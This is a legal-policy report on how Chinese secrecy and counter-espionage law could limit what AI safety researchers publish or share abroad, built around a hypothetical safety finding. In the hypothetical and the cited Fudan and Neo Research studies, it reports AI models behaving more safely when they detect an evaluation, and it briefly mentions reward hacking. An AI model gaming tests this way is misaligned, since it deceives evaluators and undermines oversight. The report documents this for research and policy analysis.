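# Chinese secrecy and counter-espionage law and its effect on AI safety researchers

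## Chinese AI safety researchers and the security laws that apply to them

China protects official information mainly through two laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets (the State Secrets Law) governs what officials may classify, who may know it and how organisations must guard it. The Counter-espionage Law covers spying, which it defines to include supplying secrets and other security-related material to foreign organisations. China's legislature revised the Counter-espionage Law in 2023 and the State Secrets Law in 2024. In 2026, according to press reports, government agencies also began requiring leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad.

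AI safety researchers study whether AI systems behave as intended, how dangerous their abilities are and how to keep them under control. Much of their work consists of finding faults in AI systems and reporting them to others, often abroad. Secrecy law could greatly restrict this work if the Chinese state ran a classified AI programme, meaning a state-led effort to build very capable AI in which much of the work is a state secret. Such a programme is hypothetical, so the question is what a safety researcher could still publish, report or discuss with foreigners if the state classified work on the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

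### Who does the research, and for whom

Chinese safety research sits mostly in universities. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, podcast notes on a two-week visit in July 2026, contrasts this with the United States, where the field grew out of nonprofits with private patrons. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Fan, Zhang and colleagues measured how AI models change their behaviour under test (*Evaluation Faking*, 2025). Tsinghua University in Beijing launched a safety hub at its College of AI in July 2026, with a European professor on the founding board. Speakers at the launch named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as centres they hope to match. These researchers are on academic career tracks, and Beijing has placed holds on the passports of academics and public-sector employees for years, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent*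 (2026).

State-backed laboratories and institutes are closer to government. Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, but *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, also lists safety-relevant work by the lab, such as the evaluation platform OpenCompass. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which the survey also covers, probably has considerable influence over AI companies because it leads an industry alliance. In February 2025 China created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

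Some of this work is also close to the security bureaucracy. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a national standards working group on AI safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the group's vice-chairs include people from a Ministry of Public Security research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

Private companies build the leading models but employ few people to study their safety. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026), two organisers whose courses often attract company employees, roughly estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported in October that Seed, the research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had created an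 Alignment & Preparedness team and wanted to hire ten researchers. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* cites a report in The Paper that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department. Other companies do safety work without a department of that name. The October 2026 issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's steps against reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi.

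A few independent groups also work on AI safety. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, publishes a yearly report on the field and runs a public monitor that compares 47 frontier models on capability and safety. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community and plan to place staff alongside the companies' safety teams to find and fix faulty training tasks.

These employers are not clearly separate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned. Shanghai AI Lab published its risk management framework jointly with Concordia AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Legal secrecy duties also depend only partly on ownership. Article 5 of the State Secrets Law requires every organisation and citizen to keep state secrets. Articles 7 and 8 place heavier duties, such as naming people responsible for secrecy, on state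 organs and on organisations that handle state secrets. A private AI company could take on these heavier duties by doing classified work for the state.

### Layers of rules and the bodies that enforce them

The rules come in four layers. The upper layers are public and general, while the lower ones are more specific and harder for outsiders to see.

| Layer | Examples | Issuer | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
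| National law | State Secrets Law; Counter-espionage Law | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Secrecy authorities; state security organs |
| State Council regulation | Implementing regulation for the State Secrets Law (Order 786); exit and entry regulation (Order 841) | State Council, China's cabinet | Secrecy authorities; immigration authorities |
| Ministry rule | Classification rules of 2025 | National Administration of State Secrets Protection | Secrecy authorities |
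| Unpublished instruction | Travel approval for leading AI staff | Government agencies that press reports do not name | Government agencies and employers |

The State Secrets Law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been classified through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited circle for a limited time (*中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, published by the state news agency Xinhua, 2024). The law also puts secrecy work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client alert *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, takes this to mean that a central Party group determines what counts as a state secret. That reading is broader than Article 3 requires, since the article gives the Party's central secrecy body charge of strategy, major policy and coordination.

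The State Council (2024) revised the regulation that implements the secrecy law. The regulation makes the head of each organisation responsible for its secrecy as a whole, and each employee directly responsible for secrecy in their own post. It also forbids organisations to classify matters that the law requires them to make public.

At the third layer, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025) gives more detailed rules on how organisations classify information. These rules rely on secrecy catalogues, which list the specific secrets in each field, their level of secrecy, how long they stay secret and who may know them. The National Administration draws up the catalogues, alone or with other central bodies, and the Central Military Commission draws up those for military matters.

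Two sets of officials do most of the enforcement. The secrecy authorities (the National Administration and its local counterparts from county level upwards) supervise how organisations classify and protect information. The state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus) enforce the Counter-espionage Law. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a law firm's guide for foreign companies, describes the state security organs as both an administrative agency and a criminal investigator. Since 2023 they have been able to impose administrative penalties for acts of espionage that do not amount to a crime. The police, the secrecy authorities and the military also have enforcement powers, and several agencies may act together in one case.

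Unpublished instructions have affected AI staff most directly, but they are known mainly from press reports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported in May that staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for foreign trips. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers collect the passports and that staff are sometimes told this is company policy. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporting that by late September the approval requirement had been extended to the spouses and children of some executives. A researcher under these restrictions may be unable to find out which rule applies to her or which office made it.

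### Timeline

- 1988: The National People's Congress Standing Committee adopted the first State Secrets Law on 5 September.
- 2010: The Standing Committee revised it. The revision took effect on 1 October, as NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) records.
- 2014: The first Counter-espionage Law replaced the National Security Law of 1993, which in spite of its name had dealt mainly with counter-espionage. Zhong Lun calls the 2014 law "somewhat hasty" and its definition of espionage narrow.
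- 2023: A full revision of the Counter-espionage Law widened that definition. It took effect on 1 July.
- 2024: The second revision of the State Secrets Law passed on 27 February, after two readings instead of the usual three, and took effect on 1 May. The revised implementing regulation, which has 74 articles according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), followed on 1 September.
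- 2025: The new classification rules took effect on 1 May.
- 2026: Order 841, the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. The official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions refined "restrictive measures" but not technical staff. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, takes it to give the authorities power to stop engineers and founders from leaving.

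### Whether frontier AI work is already secret

The State Secrets Law, its implementing regulation and the 2025 classification rules set procedures and leave the naming of particular secrets to separate catalogues. None of the three classifies frontier AI work as a whole. It is harder to establish whether a catalogue or a separate order does, because the law requires officials to announce the catalogues only "within the relevant scope", which need not include the public. An order could therefore exist even if none has been published.

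The public evidence is better, and it weighs against any blanket classification. Chinese companies still release the weights of advanced models (the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run them). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Days earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. Under that proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but the government would control transfers of the underlying technology more closely. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the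 same account assured AI companies they could carry on selling as usual.

Export controls govern the transfer of a technology, even one that many people already understand, whereas classification limits who may know something. A model that anyone can download is hardly secret, but its training methods, data or internal test results could still be.

The travel restrictions are the main sign that some officials or employers may already treat parts of frontier AI work as potentially secret. According to The Next Web, the formal reason for collecting passports is that the work could give staff access to information that may count as a state or commercial secret. Even if that is accurate, treating parts of the work this way falls well short of classifying the whole field.

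### A hypothetical case

Suppose a safety researcher works for a private AI company in China that has a contract with a state body. While testing a model under the contract, she finds that it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, so the test results make it look safer than it would be in use. She wants to publish the finding, warn someone who can act on it, and tell a colleague in London who studies the same problem.

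The finding is realistic, because researchers at Fudan have published one like it. Fan and colleagues gave models of many sizes two standard sets of harmful requests, varied how much information the models had about the test, and counted how often the answers were safe. On one of the two sets, DeepSeek-V3 gave safe answers 55% of the time with no information about an evaluation, and every time when its instructions described a formal evaluation. The team also used a second model to search the written reasoning for signs that the tested model had recognised the test. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, showed such signs in 12% of the cases where it had no information about an evaluation.

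Recognising an evaluation did not always lead to better behaviour. With records of earlier tests in its memory, DeepSeek-R1 recognised the evaluation in 92% of cases but gave safe answers in only 7%. The size of the effect varies so much between models that a researcher who found it in a new one would have something specific to report.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness that they were being tested to nearly the level of American models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the result came from the laboratory Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

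The Fudan team tested models that anyone could obtain, while the hypothetical researcher tested a model under a state contract. Her legal position depends on facts that the case deliberately leaves open: whether the contract involves state secrets, whether her own post is classified, and whether the same model is available outside the project. If the contract is classified, her result could become secret through derivative classification, which means classifying new material because it came out of work on a matter that is already classified. That could happen even though the general phenomenon has been in the open literature since May 2025.

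## State secrets and work secrets: what can be classified and who decides

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, information is a state secret only if it relates to national security, has been formally classified, and is restricted to certain people for a limited time. A safety finding therefore becomes a state secret only if someone classifies it on a basis that the rules recognise, not merely because officials want it kept quiet.

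The phrase "national security and interests" is broad, and Article 13 narrows it only a little. Under that article, organisations should classify a matter if a leak could harm the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, diplomacy or other fields. The listed areas are major decisions on state affairs, defence and the armed forces, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and national security work and criminal investigation. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection can add others, and the secrets of political parties count if they meet the same test. The entry for science and technology reads only "secret matters in science and technology". It gives no criterion, so a researcher cannot tell from it which AI results are covered.

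The 2024 revision kept the 2010 wording for the definition, list and levels of state secrets, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, a chart comparing the 2010 law, the 2023 draft and the 2024 law. The revision changed who may classify information and how secrecy passes to new material, and it added provisions on combined data and work secrets. The 2024 law still appears to be the current version, since a Japanese translation by the trade agency JETRO, updated in March 2026, gives no later one.

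### Levels and time limits

A secret's level depends on how much damage a leak would do (Article 14). The level determines how long the information may usually stay secret (Article 20) and which bodies may classify it at that level (Article 17).

| Level | Damage from a leak | Usual maximum | Bodies with their own authority to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
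| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |
| Secret (秘密) | Some damage | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |

The maximum terms have exceptions. An organisation that cannot set a declassification date must set a condition for declassification instead. The 2025 classification rules allow indefinite secrecy only where a secrecy catalogue provides for it. If a document carries no term and nobody has given written notice of one, the maximum for its level generally applies. An organisation can extend a term before it runs out.

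Even the shortest maximum secrecy period, ten years, is long for AI research. A test result from 2026 kept secret until 2036 would do little to help anyone make the tested model or its next few successors safer.

### Secrecy catalogues

Officials work from secrecy catalogues and should not classify directly from the general wording of Article 13. Under the 2025 rules, each catalogue has a main text on the basic scope of secrecy in its field and an attached list of specific secrets. The list gives each item's secrecy level, which officials must use, and the tier of government at which it arises.

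The 2024 law added a requirement that catalogues follow principles of necessity and reasonableness and rest on expert assessment. Article 15 still does not require officials to make them public, and the 2025 rules require a catalogue whose contents are state secrets to have its own classification level and secrecy term. A researcher may therefore have to comply with a catalogue she is not allowed to read.

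Public access to the catalogues seems to vary by field. A 2014 training reader from Fudan University's Party School, now online, includes the catalogue for education. The National Administration and the science ministry jointly draw up the catalogue for science and technology, but any entries it has on AI are not publicly known.

Each organisation with authority to classify then writes its own table of secrets, based on the catalogues for its field and related fields. The table lists the organisation's secrets and the departments or posts that produce them. The head of the organisation approves the table and files it with the secrecy authorities. The table probably matters more to most staff than the catalogues do.

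### How an organisation classifies something

The person handling the matter first proposes a classification level, how long it should last and who may know the secret. A responsible officer then reviews and approves the proposal (Article 16). By law, the head of the organisation is the responsible officer and can designate others, who cannot delegate the role further. The 2025 rules require a written record that names both people and gives the basis for the decision. The implementing regulation requires these steps to be taken when the secret arises, not later when someone wants to publish. In a testing project, the person handling the matter could well be the safety researcher who wrote the report, so she might have to propose the classification of her own finding.

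Bodies with their own authority to classify can delegate it in writing, usually for no more than five years. They can delegate it to an organisation that often produces secrets in their field. The 2025 rules define "often" as an average of at least six new secrets a year over the past three years. They can also delegate authority over specific matters to an organisation that does classified work for them.

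Since 2024 the national and provincial secrecy authorities have also been able to grant classification authority directly when the ordinary route does not work. The 2023 draft also let them do this, but the final text limits it to "special circumstances". The 2025 rules give examples: the applicant has no superior body, it is unclear which department is responsible for it, or its secrets span several fields. The rules also allow a grant whenever else the secrecy authorities see a need. A private AI company could easily fit these examples, because it has no superior body and its work falls under several ministries. No grant to an AI company is publicly known, but a company that received one could classify its own work without waiting for a ministry.

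An organisation without the authority to classify material must protect it before seeking a decision. If a catalogue clearly lists the item, the organisation protects it and immediately refers the decision to a body that has authority. If no catalogue lists the item but it seems to meet the criteria in the law, the organisation proposes a classification level, protects the item accordingly and reports it within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have another ten working days to decide. A new kind of AI finding could therefore be restricted for about four weeks before the authorities decide whether to classify it. The provision also means that a researcher cannot treat a finding's absence from the catalogues as permission to publish it.

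### Annual review and disputes

Article 24 requires organisations to review their secrets every year, whereas the 2010 law required only "regular" review. They must declassify an item early if it is removed from the catalogue or if disclosing it would no longer do harm. Secrecy ends automatically when the term runs out, but the organisation must still carry out a secrecy review before releasing the material.

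If organisations are unsure or disagree about whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy authorities decide (Article 25). Under the implementing regulation, an organisation that objects to an existing classification must first raise it with the body that made the classification. Until the dispute is resolved, everyone must apply the highest level that any party has proposed. The procedure is for organisations, so an individual researcher would need her employer to raise the objection.

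When investigators or courts in a criminal case over a suspected leak need to know whether the material was a state secret, and at what level, the national or provincial secrecy authority decides (Article 53). It normally has 30 days, which its head can extend by another 30. A prosecution may therefore depend on a decision by the same officials who supervise classification.

### Derivative classification

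Derivative classification is the rule most likely to apply to the finding in the hypothetical case. Article 18 covers organisations that carry out a secret matter set by a higher body or handle one that another organisation has classified. New material that needs derivative classification takes its level from the original. The 2010 law applied this rule only to matters set by a higher body. The 2024 law extends it to matters classified by any other organisation, which is the kind contractors usually handle.

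No special authority is necessary. The 2025 rules exempt derivative classification from the limits on who may classify, so a company that could not create a top-secret item itself can still, and must, mark derived material as top secret. The implementing regulation requires derivative classification in four cases:

- the new material is identical to the classified matter;
- it involves a "secret point" (密点), the specific part of a classified item that makes it secret;
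- it summarises, compiles or gives specific detail about the classified matter;
- the body that made the original classification has expressly required anyone using the matter to classify the result.

The 2025 rules add a limit on derivative classification. Organisations should not use it for material that arises from classified work but does not summarise, compile or give detail about the classified content.

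Suppose the secret points in the researcher's contract are the model's training data and planned official uses. A report that scores the model separately for each planned use would reveal details of classified content, so she would have to classify the report. Reporting only that the model behaves better when its instructions mention a test would reveal neither secret point, so on an ordinary reading the limit in the 2025 rules would protect that finding from classification.

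The contracting body could close this gap by requiring in advance that all test results carry the contract's secrecy level. The last of the four cases would then seem to apply. A researcher could still cite the limit in the 2025 rules, but an administrative department issued those rules, and the State Council's regulation ranks above them. Much therefore depends on how the contracting body words its secrecy requirements. The 2025 rules help to some extent by requiring organisations to identify and mark the secret points in classified research projects wherever they can.

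If the original classifier declassifies a secret, organisations holding material derived from it must promptly declassify that material too. If they are unsure, they may ask the original classifier, which must reply promptly.

### Secrets formed by combining data

Article 36, added in 2024, covers information that becomes secret only when combined. Under it, the secrecy authorities must guard against leaks that result from collecting and linking data, and organisations must tighten control over data that has become a state secret in this way. Under the 2025 rules, if no catalogue covers the combined data but it reaches "a certain precision or scale" and meets the law's general criteria, the organisation must protect it and refer the matter to the central body in charge of the field. The rules give no figure for precision or scale and, unlike the procedure for other unlisted matters, set no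 deadline.

Safety researchers routinely combine records that may be harmless individually. A database of test failures in every model that government bodies use would help an attacker choose targets, so an organisation could reasonably treat it as secret even if it would release any single entry.

The 2025 rules forbid organisations to classify what someone has already lawfully made public, which would protect each published result. They do not settle whether a new compilation made entirely from published results also counts as public. A researcher at a university or a company that handles state secrets would have reason to ask before building one.

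### What makes a research result secret

Older rules deal specifically with research. In November 2015 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration issued *科学技术保密规定*, the science and technology secrecy rules. A result that bears on national security and interests should be secret if a leak could have any of these effects:

- weakening the country's defence or public security capability;
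- reducing its international competitiveness in science and technology;
- holding back long-term economic and social development;
- damaging its reputation, rights and interests, or foreign relations.

The 2015 rules still appear to be in force. No replacement is publicly known, and the 2025 classification rules expressly repeal two earlier sets of rules, one on classification procedure and one on catalogues, but not the 2015 rules. A copy on a Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics website, in the science ministry's standard layout for its rules, is weak further evidence. Where the 2015 rules conflict with the 2024 law or its implementing regulation, the newer and higher-ranking texts prevail.

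These tests suit a new weapon or manufacturing process better than a fault in an AI system. News that a leading Chinese model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested could hurt the country's reputation and the developer's sales abroad. An official could argue for secrecy on the basis of reputation alone. If the police or the army used the model, an adversary might also exploit the fault, which is a much better reason to keep at least the details secret.

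The exclusions from classification help researchers. The 2015 rules forbid classifying a scientific matter if it is already public in China or abroad, if organisations cannot effectively keep it within a limited circle, or if it has no international competitive value and does not involve defence or public security. The 2025 rules also exclude matters that need to be widely known to the public. A serious fault in a model with millions of users arguably falls under this exclusion, but the organisation that wants to keep the fault secret also makes the first decision on whether it does.

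A project that was open when she joined can also produce a secret at the end, because the 2015 rules tell organisations to deal with classification when they plan a research programme, approve a project, evaluate its results and formally accept the finished work. The rules reserve the top-secret level for cases where a leak would do especially serious damage, so most research secrets should fall into the two lower levels, which have maximum terms of 20 and 10 years.

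### How secrecy duties reach a private company

A private company usually takes on the heavier secrecy duties through a contract. A body that buys classified goods or services must set their classification level, sign a secrecy agreement with the supplier and supervise the work throughout. Under the implementing regulation, the supplier must have existed in China as a legal entity for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leak in the past year. It also needs suitable premises and people responsible for secrecy, and the staff on the classified work must be Chinese nationals unless the state provides otherwise.

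Some work also requires a licence, called a secrecy qualification (保密资质). Companies need one to make, copy, repair or destroy the documents and devices that hold secrets, to integrate classified information systems, to develop and produce weapons, or to build classified military facilities. An AI company would probably need one to install its model on a ministry's classified network, but probably not if it only tested a model for the ministry. The ministry would still have to check that the testing company could keep secrets. A licensed company that breaks the rules can lose the licence and the work that depends on it, which gives its managers a strong reason to be cautious about what their safety staff publish.

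For classified research projects, the 2015 rules require signed secrecy undertakings between the commissioning body and the contractor, the contractor and the project leader, and the project leader and the researchers. Someone properly assigned to such a project should therefore know that it is classified, even if she does not know exactly which parts are secret.

A company can also come under these duties without a contract, because the 2015 rules apply when an organisation or individual produces a result that needs classifying. An organisation without the authority to classify must protect the result and request classification from its superior body, failing that from the department responsible for its field, and failing that from the provincial science department. An individual applies to the provincial science department after an evaluation has confirmed that the result is mature and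 reliable.

This duty is hard to reconcile with the 2025 classification rules, which forbid organisations to classify trade secrets as state secrets. A valuable training method that a company paid to develop itself is almost by definition a trade secret, yet losing it to a foreign rival could reduce the country's competitiveness. Neither set of rules includes a way to separate trade secrets from state secrets in such cases. On one plausible reading, a company's commercial interest never justifies classification by itself, but the state can still classify the method if a leak would independently harm national security.

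### Penalties and the incentive to classify too much

Under Article 58, officials face disciplinary sanctions if serious consequences follow from their failing to classify what they should, classifying what they should not, or neglecting the review for declassification. The penalty for neglecting that review was new in 2024. Under the 2025 rules, less serious mistakes lead to correction and criticism.

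The condition of serious consequences makes the penalties uneven, though they look balanced. Investigators can date a leak and trace it to a person. When an official needlessly classifies a safety finding, the harm is that other people do not learn of a fault, and they can hardly complain about a document they do not know exists. Article 58 also punishes those responsible when an organisation's breach of the law leads to a major leak, and the implementing regulation provides for criminal liability where a leak amounts to a crime. The regulation makes secrecy part of annual performance reviews and lists achievements that deserve rewards, such as reporting leaks and limiting their damage. The list does not mention declassifying information or refusing unjustified classification.

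Some pressures work against over-classification. The 2025 rules tell organisations to keep classification to a minimum and make it precise. Keeping secrets also takes work, because each one needs marking, controlled storage and yearly review. In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the commentator Geotechnopolit interprets the revision mainly as an attempt to make classification more precise. Geotechnopolit cites the marking of secret points within documents, which should stop officials from treating a whole document as secret because of one sentence. In an interview Geotechnopolit translated, a secrecy administration official said timely declassification was necessary for making good use of information.

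The official message to the public is broader. In an article for National Security Education Day in April 2026, Ren Kai (任凯) wrote that secrecy work must cover every area into which national security expands. An official choosing between that instruction and the principle of minimal classification will probably find it safer to classify. This is an inference from the penalties and rewards, and it does not show how often Chinese officials overclassify. It suggests that a researcher should expect officials to classify information in doubtful cases.

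### Work secrets

Work secrets are a separate, lower category. Article 64 describes them as matters that an organisation produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, that are not state secrets, and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". Organisations must take necessary measures to protect them. Under the 2023 draft, a leak had to obstruct the organisation's normal work or adversely affect national security or the public interest. The final law replaced this test with the vaguer "certain adverse effects" and left the details to separate rules.

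No general rules of that kind appear to have been published. The implementing regulation partly fills the gap by requiring central state bodies to define the work secrets in their own fields and file the definitions with the secrecy administration, but it does not require them to publish the definitions. It also provides for disciplinary sanctions against those directly responsible for a serious leak.

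Critics of the revision say the category of work secrets lets officials extend secrecy to almost anything they would prefer to keep quiet. The wording supports them, since leaking nearly any embarrassing document has some adverse effect. Geotechnopolit disagrees and describes the provision as a duty aimed mainly at government staff. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already obliged officials to keep work secrets, and the United States has a comparable category called Controlled Unclassified Information. Geotechnopolit also says that Chinese legislators often use general wording to leave room for later rules. It nevertheless concedes that the provision adds ambiguity, and wants the coming rules to define work secrets narrowly and not extend the duty to ordinary citizens and businesses.

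The narrower reading fits the text better for a purely private company. Article 64 addresses state organs and organisations that handle state secrets, and a company that handles none is neither. But many safety researchers work elsewhere. In 2012, a teacher-training university in Guangdong adopted secrecy rules that already applied the term "work secrets" to matters arising in teaching, research and management, and forbade staff to spread them without approval. A researcher at a public university, a state laboratory or a company with a classified contract could therefore face a work-secrets rule even if nothing in her project is a state secret. The consequences are milder than for state secrets, but the category is much easier to apply because it needs no catalogue entry or classification level.

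### The hypothetical finding under three kinds of funding

The hypothetical researcher's legal position changes considerably with who paid for her work, even though the experiment is the same.

| Who paid | Most likely status of the finding | Who decides first | What she could most plausibly discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Trade secret | The company | Whatever the company agrees to release |
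| A civilian state body | Depends on the contract: open, work secret or state secret | The contracting body and the company | The general phenomenon, without project details |
| The military | State secret, at least at first | The military client and the company | Published work by others |

If the company paid for the research, the finding most probably belongs to it as a trade secret. *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that rules in force since 1 June explicitly protect data and algorithms for the first time, which strengthens the company's position. The company can forbid the researcher to publish, but that is a commercial decision it can reverse at any time.

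The finding would be a state secret only if someone classified it, and the grounds for doing so are weak because the general phenomenon is already public. If the company has also released the model's weights, anyone can repeat the test, so no organisation could restrict the result to a limited group of people. The case for classification would be stronger if the model were unreleased and the report revealed how the company had trained it.

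Under a contract with a civilian state body, she would first need to know whether the project is classified. If it is not, the contracting body might still treat her report as a work secret, because it obtained the report in the course of its functions and a leak could embarrass it. It could also decide whether to classify the work when accepting it. If the project was classified from the start, the tests for derivative classification apply. She might then be able to separate a general statement about how models respond to tests from the scores, prompts and planned uses that belong to the contract. The company's responsible officer would have to agree, and the separation would be easier to defend if the contract specified which points are secret.

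Military work is the least transparent of the three. It has its own secrecy catalogues, and the 2015 science rules leave defence research to the rules of other departments. Chinese universities also manage such work separately. The general archive rules of Tsinghua University (2025) cover both civilian and military research projects, but additional rules govern the records of defence projects and put a different office in charge of them. Companies probably also keep military projects on separate systems and under separate managers.

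The exclusion for public knowledge should still apply to the Fudan paper in principle, since the military cannot make the paper secret by repeating its experiment. But even confirming that a particular military model has the fault would reveal something about a weapon or command system. She could keep discussing the published research, though she would have to avoid hinting that her own results agreed with it.

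## Espionage: when passing on information becomes an offence

The Counter-espionage Law can apply to unclassified information. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included supplying foreigners with documents and data that relate to national security and interests. A safety researcher therefore has to work out whether she may send a finding abroad even if it is not a state secret.

### The six kinds of espionage

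Article 4 lists six kinds of activity, given here from the Chinese text of the law:

1. Activity that endangers China's national security, when a spy organisation or its agent carries it out, instigates it or funds it, or when someone else colludes with them.
2. Joining a spy organisation, accepting a task from one or from its agent, or going over to one (投靠).
3. Stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, or other documents, data, materials or articles related to national security and interests, when a foreign party other than a spy organisation is involved. The item also covers inducing state officials to defect.
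4. Cyberattacks by or for a spy organisation on state organs, organisations that handle secrets, or critical information infrastructure.
5. Pointing out targets to an enemy.
6. Other espionage activities.

Another paragraph extends the law to spying on a third country from Chinese territory, or with the help of Chinese citizens, if the spying also endangers China's security.

Items 1, 2 and 4 require a link to a spy organisation or its agent. Under the State Council's 2017 implementing rules, written for the earlier version of the law, the Ministry of State Security decides which organisations and people count as spy organisations or agents. An agent is someone who endangers China's national security, or gets others to do so, on the instructions or with the funding of a spy organisation or one of its members. No general public list of these organisations appears to exist, so a researcher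 cannot check a foreign institute against one before working with it.

The 2014 law listed five kinds of espionage, according to *Definition of "Espionage Activities"*, a 2023 note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The 2023 revision listed cyberattacks as a separate item, added going over to a spy organisation and spying on third countries, and expanded the material protected under item 3.

The second draft, from December 2022, would have made it espionage to give a spy organisation information about security vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This would have mattered to people who look for faults in AI systems. The legislature's official gazette records that some legislators, experts and members of the public asked for a clearer account of what cyber-espionage involves. The drafters rewrote the item to cover attacks instead. Information about a vulnerability could still fall under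 item 3, but the law does not single it out.

### What item 3 covers

Item 3 is the most likely to affect a researcher, because it applies even when no spy organisation is involved. The foreign party can be a university, a company, a newspaper or a single scientist. The 2017 rules also count as foreign parties the Chinese branches of foreign organisations and anyone living in China without Chinese nationality. A colleague in London is therefore a foreign party, as is a European professor working in Beijing.

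A Chinese citizen comes under item 3 if a foreign party instigates or funds what she does, or if she colludes with one. Under the 2017 rules, collusion (勾结) means planning or acting together with a foreign party, taking its money or instructions, or getting its support, in each case to carry out espionage that harms national security. The definition is partly circular, since the activity must already be espionage. Writing a paper with a foreigner is not in itself collusion, but a joint project, a foreign grant or an email asking for data could easily establish the foreign involvement that item 3 requires if the material turns out to be protected.

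The forbidden acts are stealing (窃取), prying (刺探), buying (收买) and illegally providing (非法提供). In the Chinese text, "illegally" modifies only "providing". The official English version, the NPC Standing Committee's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), also applies it to buying. An English reader could therefore conclude that an ordinary lawful purchase is always safe, but the Chinese wording supports this less clearly.

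The word "illegally" in the item implies that some transfers of information are lawful, but the law does not define it. The natural reading is that another rule, such as the State Secrets Law or an export control, must forbid the transfer. In July 2025, the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, warned that smuggling rare earths, which the Chinese state owns, could count as espionage under the revised law as well as an export offence. If that is right, the export controls on AI technologies that the Chinese government proposed in October 2026 could work the same way. Sending a controlled training method abroad without a licence would be illegal provision, and a prosecutor would then need to show only that the method related to national security and that there was a foreign link.

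The law protects state secrets, intelligence, and a new third category, "other documents, data, materials or articles related to national security and interests". The Chinese text reads "national security *and* interests" (国家安全和利益), while the official translation has "national security *or* interests". The NPC Standing Committee's *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023), a second English version on a commercial legal database, omits "interests".

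These differences affect how far the law seems to extend. A purely economic interest would be enough under "or", while "and" would let a defence lawyer argue that a document must bear on both security and interests. Relying on the "and" would be unwise, because this is a stock phrase in Chinese law that also appears in the definition of a state secret. The version without "interests" is the most misleading, because it makes the law look narrower than it is. The word "other" (其他) better supports a narrow reading, since it places the new category alongside secrets and intelligence and suggests material of similar importance.

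### The matching crimes and their penalties

Under Article 53 of the Counter-espionage Law, espionage that amounts to a crime leads to criminal liability, but the offences and their prison terms are in the Criminal Law. Five of these offences could apply to a researcher.

| Offence | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage (Art. 110) | Joining a spy organisation, accepting its tasks, or pointing out targets to an enemy | Ten years to life; three to ten years in less serious cases |
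| Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad (Art. 111) | Stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing them for a foreign party | Five to ten years; ten years to life if especially serious; up to five years if minor |
| Illegally obtaining state secrets (Art. 282) | Stealing, prying into or buying them, with no foreign link | Up to three years; three to seven if serious |
| Leaking state secrets (Art. 398) | Disclosing them deliberately or through negligence, in serious circumstances | Up to three years; three to seven if especially serious |
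| Supplying trade secrets abroad (Art. 219-1) | Stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing them for a foreign party | Up to five years, or only a fine; five years or more if serious |

Both espionage and supplying secrets or intelligence abroad can carry the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave. Penalties are generally much heavier when the recipient is foreign. Someone who leaks a secret inside China usually faces at most three years in prison, while someone who sends a single highly secret item to a foreigner normally faces five to ten.

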